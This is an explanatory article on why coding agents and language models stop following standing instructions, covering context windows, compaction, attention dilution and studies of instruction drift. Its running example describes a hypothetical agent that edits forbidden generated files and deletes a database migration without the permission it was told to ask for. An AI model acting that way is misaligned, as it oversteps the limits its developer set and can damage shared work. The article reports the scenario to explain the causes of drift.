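# Why language models do not retain instructions the way a junior engineer learns a codebase

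## What does a language model have for a memory?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding it. Software companies have used these models to build coding agents, which take requests in plain English, read and change a project's files, run commands and report back. Developers give these agents standing instructions, much as they would a new colleague, but often find that the instructions do not last. How long an instruction lasts depends mostly on where its text is kept, because using the model does not change the model itself.

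Suppose a developer starts a coding agent on Monday and gives it three rules for the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The agent must never edit the generated files in `gen/`, because another program writes them and will overwrite any change. It must run the formatter, a tool that lays code out in a uniform style, before each commit. It must ask before deleting a migration, one of a series of scripts that change the database's structure, because other people's databases may depend on it. A new hire hears the same three rules that day.

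The agent follows the three rules for a couple of hours. Then a test fails because of a wrong type in a generated file, and the agent edits the file in `gen/` by hand, even though the rule against this is still in the text that the model reads at every step. By mid-afternoon the session has grown so long that the software replaces most of it with a summary, which lists the finished and remaining work but omits the rule on migrations. An hour later the agent deletes a migration that looks redundant, without asking. On Tuesday the developer opens a new session, which contains none of Monday's text, and the agent commits unformatted code. The new hire may well break a rule too, but probably does not need to hear all three again.

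To the developer, these look like the same problem three times, but each has a different cause and needs a different fix. The edit in `gen/` is a case of instruction drift, a gradual fall in compliance with an instruction that is still in front of the model. The rule has too little influence on the model's computation compared with everything added since. It may help to repeat the rule late in the session, or to have a script block all writes to `gen/`. In the migration, the rule was missing because of compaction, the developers' term for replacing a long history with a shorter version. The fix is to keep the rule out of the text that gets summarised, or to put it back afterwards. Tuesday's session started empty, as every new session does, so somebody has to supply the rules again, for instance in a file that loads at the start. Such a file doesn't prevent drift, and the agent can be editing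 `gen/` again by Tuesday noon. A model with room for more text would delay compaction, but its Tuesday session would still start empty.

The comparison with an employee became common after June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that models do not get better at a job over time as people do. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, the essay was popular, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that the problem was easier than it looks.

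### Weights and context

A model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens per page. The developer's three rules take up perhaps 30 tokens.

How the model responds to those tokens depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the output is useful, and the adjusting stops when the company puts the model into service. Transformer points out that telling the model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Telling it to stay out of `gen/` doesn't change them either.

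At each step, then, the model computes

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, x₁ to xₙ for the tokens in front of the model, and the result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually with some element of chance, appends it, and runs the computation again on n + 1 tokens. Nothing else goes in. Yesterday's conversation does not, nor does the number of times the developer has made the same complaint, unless somebody writes it into x₁ to xₙ.

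A language model's context is the text it can read at one time, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. The window has to hold the standing instructions, every message from either side, the contents of files, the output of commands, the descriptions of the available tools, and the answer the model is writing.

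So the agent on Tuesday has lost less than it might seem. It can still explain what a migration is and why deleting one is risky, because thousands of documents about migrations shaped its weights. But this developer's preference to be asked first was not in any training document and existed only as a few tokens in Monday's context.

Some chat products appear to remember their users from one conversation to the next. Transformer reports that, for Anthropic's model Claude, the product stores information from chats in a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. The stored information reaches the model as text in its context, like any other input, and the model's weights do not change.

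### What the harness does

Every computation starts from only the model's weights and context, so a conversation depends on the harness, the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and stores the files. At nine o'clock, the harness sends the model a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or operator places at the start of the context, followed by the message with the three rules. The model answers that it has understood. At five past nine, the developer asks for a new feature, and the harness sends the system prompt and the three rules again, followed by the model's answer and the new request. Anthropic documents this as normal, with the input for each turn containing all the previous history plus the current message. If the harness left out the nine o'clock message, the model's only sign of the rules would be its earlier "understood", without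 the message it was answering.

An agent does this far more often than a chatbot, because most of its calls to the model don't wait for a person. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins when the user's message goes to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries it out, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call. The user's next message starts the loop again from the accumulated context. A session includes all of these loops, starting from an empty context.

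The same study draws on logs of 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the median call to a Claude model, the system read back about 126,000 tokens of history and added 857 new ones. Where the context grew from one Claude call to the next, it grew by 1,719 tokens on average. Excluding the initial context, a run of sixty calls at that rate would end with about 100,000 tokens in the context, and the input across all sixty calls would total about three million. Re-reading old text accounted for about 60 per cent of the estimated cost.

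Providers reduce that cost with a cache, which can be mistaken for memory. While the model processes a context, it computes intermediate values for each token, and the provider keeps these for a while so that the next call can reuse them. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week of June 2026. Once a user had been idle for more than ten minutes, the cache was usually almost empty, so the next call cost more and the system rebuilt the values from the text. In about 6 per cent of sessions, a different model took over partway. It could not use the previous model's cache, but carried on from the same history. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found that a session of Microsoft's research agent passes through 4.5 separate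 serving endpoints on average. None of those endpoints has to retain anything about the user, because the transcript links the calls into one session.

The transcript of a coding session consists mostly of the agent's own actions. Liu and colleagues found that 87 per cent of model calls followed from the agent's previous step and only 13 per cent from a new user message. The median call contained 68,000 tokens, so thirty tokens of rules would make up less than 0.05 per cent of its context. On average, conversation history made up 48 per cent of the input, tool-call messages 28 per cent, the system prompt 14 per cent, and repository instructions and other material the remaining 10 per cent.

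Harnesses also insert reminders, skill instructions and scheduled prompts that are labelled as user messages. In the real sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests of agent behaviour, the harness wrote about a quarter of the "user" messages in Claude Code and more than two thirds of those in another agent, OpenClaw. This lets the harness repeat a rule that the developer stated only once. It also means that the developer's sentence about `gen/` appears among "user" messages that the developer didn't write.

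### How long the windows and the sessions are

In late 2026 the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification of a model released in September, lists a window of one million tokens, with up to 128,000 tokens of output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens in total, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic equates a million tokens with about 2,500 pages. The window size depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 200,000 tokens in one of its applications, 500,000 in its chat and up to a million in Claude Code.

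When the history outgrows the window, the harness must shorten it before sending a request, because Anthropic's servers reject any request whose input alone is too long. The harness can drop the oldest messages first, which would remove the developer's three rules before anything else, but long agent sessions usually use compaction. Even when the history fits, accuracy and recall fall as the context fills, according to Anthropic.

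Most sessions never come near the limit.

| Product | User messages per session | Model calls per session | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | median 3, mean 6.1 | median 15, mean 40.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Claude Code and Codex | median 1, mean 9.2 | mean about 83 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research | mean 2.6 | median 13 | Arya and colleagues |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat | mean 2.3 | median 3 | Arya and colleagues |

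The Copilot figures are the best guide to ordinary coding work, though they cover only one week and only American users. The Claude Code and Codex logs come from the 43 developers around one research project, who seem to have used their agents heavily. Both sources show much the same pattern, with many short sessions and a few enormous ones. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes, while the mean was over an hour, much of it spent waiting for the user. In the *TraceDance* data, the average Claude Code session ended with about 62,000 tokens in its context, roughly a sixteenth of a million-token window.

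The developer's Monday session is therefore unusual. One Copilot session in ten ran for about three hours or more, and the agent had been running for about that long when it edited `gen/` at noon. Compaction occurred in 7.8 per cent of sessions, but those sessions used 44 per cent of all tokens, so a good part of agents' work passes through a summary. The longest runs are also getting longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of a model from November 2026, advertises engineering runs that last for days.

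What happened on Tuesday can happen to anyone who opens a second session. Among the users Liu and colleagues class as coders, who mix reading, editing and running code, the median user had five sessions in the week and so started from an empty context about five times. Agents start over even sooner on GitHub's cloud service, where they work on a remote machine. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered records of 635,886 runs on public repositories there. Each new request on a task, even a follow-up comment on the same piece of work, starts the agent in a fresh sandbox, a temporary computing environment. A rule the developer gave in the previous request reaches the new run only if it was saved outside that sandbox and the platform puts it back in the context.

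## Why does an instruction lose its hold while the model can still read it?

When the agent edited the file in `gen/` at noon, the rule against it was still in the context, but the text around it had grown from a few thousand tokens to perhaps a hundred thousand. The usual explanation of instruction drift is that a model has a fixed amount of attention, so a rule's share shrinks as the text around it grows. Experiments on small models support this explanation, but it leaves out a good deal, including the effects of the agent's own earlier actions and the user's latest request.

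### How a model divides its attention

A model uses attention to weigh the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each of the model's stacked layers contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers called the query from the newest token, and another list, called the key, from every token in the context. To score a token, the head multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the sum. The better the key matches the query, the higher the score.

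The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N))

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, aⱼ is its share, and N is the number of tokens in the context. The shares are all positive and add up to 1. The head also computes a third list for each token, the value. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its token's share, so a token with a tiny share usually adds very little.

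Because the shares add up to 1, every new token takes something from the tokens already there. Suppose that the rule about `gen/` takes up 20 tokens, that each of them scores 4 points more than any other token, and that the n other tokens all score the same. Four points make a rule token count e⁴ times as much as an ordinary one, or about 55 times. The share of the whole rule is

20e⁴ / (20e⁴ + n)

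| Other tokens in the context | Share of the rule | Advantage needed to keep 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 4.0 points |
| 20,000 | 5% | 6.3 points |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 8.6 points |

The rule and its scores are the same in every row of the middle column. The share stays steady only if e raised to the advantage grows in proportion to n, so the advantage has to rise by ln 10, about 2.3 points, for each tenfold increase in length.

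The figure of 4 points is invented, and real heads do not give all other tokens the same score, but the logarithm does not depend on these simplifications. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a general version for one relevant token among many irrelevant ones with random scores. If the relevant token's score advantage stays fixed, its share of attention goes to zero as the context grows. Keeping that share constant requires an advantage that grows with ln N. Researchers call this effect attention dilution or, in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), attention fading.

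The formula also predicts how much reminders should help. In a context of 200,000 tokens, a second copy of the rule raises its share from 0.5 to about 1 per cent, and getting back to 35 per cent would take a hundred copies. If a single reminder helps much more than that, the length of the context can't be the only reason the rule loses its hold.

### Drift within eight rounds

Discussion of attention's role in drift began with an early experiment in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London,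 and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that it was in French.

They wrote 100 such system prompts and averaged the results over 200 conversations between random pairs. LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model from Meta, followed its instruction less and less over the eight rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that drift exists than of how often current models fail. Drift can also happen without a very long context, since the LLaMA2 model that the team examined most closely could read only 4,096 tokens.

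Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one head of that smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share fell as each conversation went on. They proposed this "attention decay" as the reason for the drift, but noted that they had only observed the two occurring together.

Length alone doesn't quite explain their curve, either. The share stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas length alone would make it fall with each new token. Their geometric explanation is that a model's internal representations of its own text stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt set, while the other speaker's words add new directions. The experiment covered only chat, but if this carries over to coding agents, a thousand tokens of test output would weaken the effect of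 the rule about `gen/` more than a thousand tokens of the agent's own prose.

The same study also tested split-softmax, a method for restoring the lost attention. It raises the system prompt's total share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks all the other shares to make room. With k at one half, a share of 5 per cent becomes 22 per cent. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its instructions better but did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, with a similar loss on MMLU, and worked better in the later rounds.

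### Does a small share mean a small influence?

A more direct test measures how the rule affects the model instead of how much attention it gets. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, in phrasing, in language or altogether. Xiang placed each prompt in a pair before the same passage of human-written text and compared the model's internal state at matching points in the passage. Since the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt.

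In small trained models, with up to about 1.5 billion weights, the difference between two prompts' effects shrank roughly as t^−0.6 beyond the first layers, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Each tenfold increase in distance left about a quarter of the influence, whereas pure dilution would leave a tenth. The difference started out larger for two unrelated prompts than for two that differed in one word, but it shrank at about the same rate.

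Xiang then cancelled the dilution in Pythia-160m, a research model with 160 million weights, by adding the calculated correction, a bonus that grew with the logarithm of the length, to every prompt token's score. The exponent in a deep layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence faded far more slowly. As a control, Xiang applied an equally strong bonus that did not favour the prompt, and the exponent fell only to 0.53. Dilution is therefore one cause of the fading in this model.

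The full bonus made the model 16 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. A quarter of the bonus made it less than 1 per cent worse but hardly slowed the fading. Xiang also reports that a mild bonus makes models follow instructions more closely, though they start to echo the instruction's wording. In conversations, a constant bonus did as well as one that grew with length, so the extra attention seems to matter more than the exact correction for dilution. All these measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens, a small fraction of a coding agent's context.

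The same experiments show that a token's share of attention is a poor guide to its influence. In trained models, the first token and some separators receive large shares but pass on no information specific to the prompt. A prompt can also influence the output without receiving any attention itself, because later tokens carry information about it that the model picks up when it attends to them. In an untrained network, nearly all of the prompt's late influence was indirect in this way, and training sharply reduced this indirect influence. A rule can also continue to have an effect through text the model wrote because of it. If the agent writes at ten o'clock that it will regenerate a file instead of editing it, that sentence is still in the context at noon, much closer than the rule to the text the model is then writing.

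Attention heads also differ from one another, and an average over a whole layer hides these differences. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a small model that reads up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, and names the one that answers a question. As the collection grew, the part of one layer's attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Yet at every size, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. Some heads had found the document, but the irrelevant material outweighed their contribution.

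The model's accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8 per cent at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2 per cent at a million. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and attending to fewer documents at a time together raised it to 20 per cent. Dilution explains only part of the fall. A conventional search system compares the question with each document separately, so dilution cannot affect it, yet its accuracy on the same questions fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent. The larger collections contained more documents that closely resembled the right one, which made the task harder for any method.

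Changes to the attention mechanism can help a model retrieve distant text. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), one model's success rate at finding a single planted item in 64,000 tokens rose from 1 to 100 per cent when its attention scores were scaled logarithmically. The same change raised the rate from 0 to 83 per cent with several similar items, but the rate reached only 21 per cent on a task that requires following a variable through a series of assignments. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different amounts of scaling, so a single correction for all of them is not enough. Neither result concerns instructions, but both suggest that distance alone need not make a rule unreadable.

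Finding a planted item is also easier than obeying a rule, because the question identifies what to look for. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that attention in long contexts often spreads thin or settles on the most recent text unless an obvious keyword points further back. A request to commit the morning's work contains no keyword that points to the formatter. The model has to recall the rule unprompted at each of perhaps several hundred steps, and a test with one question and one planted answer gives little evidence of whether it can.

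Good performance on such tests does not reliably carry over to harder searches either. Gollapudi and colleagues also tried MSA-4B, a larger model trained for inputs of several million tokens. It is nearly perfect at finding planted sentences, but its accuracy on the web-search questions fell from 93.8 per cent with 500 documents to 16 per cent with 10,000.

Researchers call a model's poor use of material in the middle of a long input "lost in the middle", and the general decline in its performance as the input grows "context rot". The first problem is probably more likely to affect a rule that the developer adds at eleven o'clock and follows with an afternoon of work than the three original rules, which stay near the beginning of the context all day.

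### Imitating its own earlier turns

Much of what surrounds a rule in an agent's context is the agent's own output. Language models are good at picking up a pattern from a few examples, so after three answers in one form they tend to give the fourth in the same form. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents wrongly treat their own past replies as such examples, an effect they call conversational inertia.

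The first evidence is a pattern in the attention shares. As an agent wrote each token of a reply, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its previous replies. As the context grew, attention to earlier replies rose steadily, attention to the user's input stayed about the same, and attention to the system prompt fell, so the growing context does not take attention from everything equally.

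They then compared ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes, games, household tasks and web shopping. The simplest was to keep all of it. Another was to let it build up to twelve rounds, cut it back to the latest one, and repeat.

| Model | Average score with full history | Average score with periodic cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 59.2 |
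| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 71.1 |

The agents with the full history did worse than those with some rounds deleted, even though they had strictly more information. Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary did not clearly improve results further. Cutting did not always help, since GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history in two of the eight environments. Wan and colleagues also warn that cutting fails when a task depends on something from early on, so it would fail when a task depends on a rule in the deleted rounds.

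Cutting the history reduces both dilution and imitation, so these scores cannot separate their effects. In a second experiment that separates them better, the researchers fine-tuned models to prefer the action they would have taken with a short history over the one they took with a long history. With the full history still in context, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama3.1-8B's did not improve (48.3 before, 47.9 after). Imitation therefore seems to be a real cause in at least one small model, but the size of its effect is uncertain, and the scores measure task success rather than obedience to a rule.

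If inertia does affect rules, a first violation makes a second more likely. Until noon, the developer's context contained a rule against editing generated files and no example of the agent breaking it. The agent's edit at noon added an example, much closer to the end of the context than the rule. A new hire who makes the same mistake has a reason to be more careful afterwards, but the agent has a precedent for repeating it, unless someone corrects the mistake in the transcript.

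### Competition from newer text

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot under test gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, though it had seen only replies that followed that instruction. For example, a chatbot told to speak French might also become joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. Forgetting alone would have returned the chatbot to its ordinary behaviour, so the partner's words had an effect of their own.

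Newer text seems to weaken the influence of older text partly because the newer text is relevant to the current task. When Xiang replaced the shared passage with sentences in random order, the prompt's influence lasted longer in the deep layers of trained models. One likely reason is that a coherent passage gives those layers something useful and recent to attend to, though Xiang has not tested this. The text in a coding session is very coherent. Each test result bears directly on the next edit, and most of these results have nothing to do with the formatter.

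Sometimes the newer text conflicts with the rule. At noon, the agent was trying to make a test pass, and the quickest way was to change the type in the generated file. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an argument that attention in these models lacks executive control, the ability to strengthen focus on a task as distractions build up. It adds that sycophancy may worsen the problem, because training rewards models for replies that users expect and like.

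An unclear instruction can also look like one that has faded. In the simulations of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents worked with a budget and a stock of investments. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini strayed from its goal when the system prompt did not explicitly require it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. It kept to the goal consistently once that requirement was explicit. Most of the other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with the clearer prompt. The developer's rule to ask before deleting a migration is similarly unclear about what counts as permission. If the developer later tells the agent to clear out everything unused, the agent may well take that as permission.

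### Practice on short conversations

Li and colleagues thought the underlying cause was training, but they did not test this. Developers had trained the models of that time to continue texts and to give good answers in single exchanges, then deployed them in open-ended conversations. Some evidence on this question has since come from a project with a different purpose.

*DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter, a small add-on network that lets a user set how strongly a model follows an instruction. The adapter adjusts the model's internal state at every token. It works from the instruction and the sixteen most recent positions, so a longer conversation does not dilute the instruction in the adapter's computation. In one test, Gemma-2-9B answered ten requests in a row under a single instruction to work a theme, such as superhero stories, into its answers. Two other models rated how strongly each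 answer showed the theme on a scale from 0 to 2.

When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the rating fell from 1.44 in the first turn to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no instruction. When the adapter replaced the written instruction, the rating fell less, from 1.55 to 1.13 and then 0.69 over the same turns. An influence that acts on every token therefore lasts better than text that the model read once, as the dilution account predicts.

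Dilution explains the details less well. The written instruction lost more than half its effect after a single exchange, when there was little text to dilute it. The model may have taken the instruction to apply mainly to the request it came with, a misreading that would look just like drift. The adapter also weakened, although length does not dilute its instruction. Over turns two to ten, its ratings averaged 0.65 lower than for the same requests asked separately.

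Training appears to explain much of the adapter's decline, since adding some longer conversations to the training data removed most of the loss. The researchers trained another version on examples, half of which began with one to four unrelated turns. On an overall score that also counts fluency and relevance, this version stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original fell to 0.75 by the tenth.

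That is the best support here for the diagnosis of Li and colleagues, but it concerns an adapter, which receives the instruction again at each token. The researchers gave the same longer training to a variant that fine-tunes the model slightly and reads the instruction from one line of text at the start of its first reply. This variant scored 0.12 in the tenth turn. A plausible reason is that the added turns were unrelated to the instruction, so the training never required the model to carry an instruction from one turn to the next. Training on long conversations may teach a model to keep following rules only if the conversations include rules that apply across turns.

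### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute what these results suggest, that a model drifts further from its instructions the longer it works. They had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed constraints: exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone, and 100 to 200 words. Each new turn brought a request that worked against these constraints, such as to sound more conversational or to add a personal anecdote. They measured drift as the gap between the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The gap is zero when the two agree completely.

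The gap did not keep growing. It moved up and down around a level that differed from model to model, and the researchers describe it with the equation

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where Dₜ is the gap at turn t, g is a systematic pull that depends on the current gap, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls a large gap back down, the gap settles around an equilibrium. To find it, they fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, and took the point −a/b at which the expected change is zero. The slope b was negative in every case, which they read as a restoring force.

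The data don't fully support that reading. Without reminders, the slopes for the three models were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. A slope of −1 would also result if the gap at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, independent of the previous turn and with no mechanism correcting it. The data are good evidence that the gap did not build up over eight turns, but weak evidence that a mechanism corrects it. The gap is also an indirect measure, since a model can use different wording from GPT-4.1 and still obey every constraint.

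Eight turns are too few to distinguish a plateau from a slowing decline, and dilution alone would produce a slowing decline. With turns of equal length and the exponent of 0.6 that Xiang measured, a prompt would lose about a third of its influence between the first turn and the second, but only 8 per cent between the seventh and the eighth. On a chart with any noise, the later part of that curve would look flat, but the losses would still add up over a session of several hundred calls.

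Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders by having models play customers with a fixed goal in simulated service conversations and restating the goal at turns four and seven. The average gap shrank by 6 to 12 per cent, and another model's rating of how well the customer kept to its goal rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. The benefit varied by model. In the fitted equations, a reminder lowered the equilibrium of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised that of the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

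In one of their examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B had to stay within 130 words but wrote 170 and then 160 as the conflicting requests came in. After a reminder, it wrote 125. Repetition also had a large effect in *DIAL*'s theme test, where the rating in the tenth turn was 1.27 when every message included the instruction and 0.20 when the model received it once.

One more copy of a rule adds little to the rule's share of a long context, so a reminder probably works as well as it does because of its position. It comes after the agent's own earlier turns and next to the current request, which makes it as recent as the text it competes with and leaves less doubt that the rule still applies. Some systems, such as the one in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), automate this by keeping the rules in a fixed place in every input. A reminder about `gen/` at 11:45 would have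 made the agent more likely to follow the rule at noon. By three o'clock that reminder would have been old text too, and in some of the simulated conversations the models had begun to drift again within a few turns.

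## How often do models drop instructions in long sessions?

The rate varies so much with the model and the rule that a single figure would mislead. In one test from April 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B followed a ban on bullet points in every run at the 25th turn of a conversation, while Mistral Large 3 broke the same ban in 80 per cent of its runs. The main tests are much shorter than the developer's Monday session, and some of the best-known figures have little to do with forgetting. The tests also differ in what they count as a failure, which may be a wrong final answer, a broken formatting rule, an unauthorised action or a complaint from the user.

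### Requirements that arrive one at a time

One of those figures, a fall of 39 per cent, comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. The researchers took tasks that fit in a single message and split each one into pieces they call shards. For example, one task asks for a database query that finds the stores with more products than the average store. In the split version, the user first asks for "large stores", then says that size depends on the number of products, then that "large" means above average, and finally that only the names are needed.

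GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the model's last reply. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries, arithmetic problems and summaries. They ran each instruction ten times on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

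On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower, in relative terms, when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for instance, fell from 93 to 46 per cent on database queries and from 97 to 73 per cent on Python functions. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the change in wording explains little of the loss.

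Running each instruction ten times let Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16 per cent and raised unreliability by 112 per cent. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but they did not do it consistently. Removing randomness from token selection still left a gap of about 30 points.

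The researchers trace much of this to early guesses. A model often proposes a full solution before it has all the requirements, fills the gaps with assumptions, and keeps building on that solution even when later messages contradict it. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent for an export of the customer list and mention only after the first draft that it must leave out closed accounts. The agent might then patch the draft instead of rethinking it. This weakness differs from dropping a rule that the agent had been following.

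Three other results suggest that forgetting plays a fairly small part. All the conversations fitted within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell sharply even when the instruction was split into only two pieces, whereas gradual forgetting should do more damage as the turns add up. Repeating all the earlier pieces with each new one improved scores by 15 to 20 per cent, but scores were still lower than when the whole instruction came in a single message. However, the researchers found that the models relied too heavily on the first and last turns and somewhat neglected the middle ones.

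*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations of this kind, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51 per cent of the failures became successes and 15 per cent of the successes became failures. Scores rose by 22 points when the task was to write calls to other software and fell by 13 when it was to write Python, perhaps because an earlier draft of a function contains useful work.

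Some of those reversals would have happened in any rerun because the models' output varies. But in a control with 40 selected conversations, Qwen3-14B scored 36 points higher with its earlier replies blanked out than when it answered again with them intact. A model's own early text can seriously harm its later answers, but a harness that always deletes that text would also lose some good work.

### A rule stated once

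VerIFY is closer to the developer's situation, because it tests whether a model still follows a rule from the first message. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University, introduces the test. It uses 28 rules that a program can check, such as answering in three sentences or never using the word "green". The model receives a rule, then up to 49 turns of trivia questions or everyday dialogue, and then a final question. The program checks whether the final answer follows the rule. Half of the final questions tempt the model to break it, for example by asking what colour grass is on a sunny day when "green" is forbidden.

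Gemma 2 27B complied with instructions less and less as conversations grew from a few turns to 50. Even the 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, and a coding agent may read more than that when it opens a single large file.

The researchers took the earlier replies in these conversations from existing collections, not from the models under test, and prepared three versions: one in which every reply kept the rule, one in which every reply broke it, and one left unchanged. All four models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, complied most often after replies that had kept the rule and far less often after replies that had broken it. Whether the earlier replies had kept the rule mattered more in longer conversations.

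VerIFY therefore gives direct evidence that one violation makes the next more likely, which the experiments on conversational inertia only suggested. But all four models are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but continue to obey requirements. In the experiment, a model follows a fixed script to investigate a fault in a web application. In the second turn, it reads a policy file with three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

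Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models, but recorded results for each rule for only four of the models. The table shows the share of reports that followed each of three rules at turn 5 and at turn 25. Almost every figure is based on 30 runs.

| Model | Never use bullet points | Include the incident number | End with an audit marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
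| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Mistral's results fit the claim well, but the other models' results fit it less well. Qwen left the required audit marker out of more than half of its reports. Nemotron got much better at meeting both requirements as the session went on, and Gemma had no trouble with any rule.

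The fall in the prohibitions also comes mostly from one rule, the ban on bullet points. The bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87 per cent of reports for all four models at every depth. Compliance with the ban on code blocks fell sharply only in Mistral. Models tend to use bullet points in detailed incident reports, so a fairer conclusion may be that some models stop following rules that go against a strong tendency.

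Requirements may still have an advantage, because each time a model follows one, it leaves an example in the transcript that it can copy later. Following a prohibition leaves no such example. Gamage raises this explanation but could not separate it from the effect of a longer context. If it is right, the agent is more likely to keep following the developer's rule about the formatter than the rule about `gen/`, since every formatted commit adds another example. The formatter would then be a poor test of whether the agent is following the other rules, but a developer who sees it run before each commit could easily assume that the agent is still following all three.

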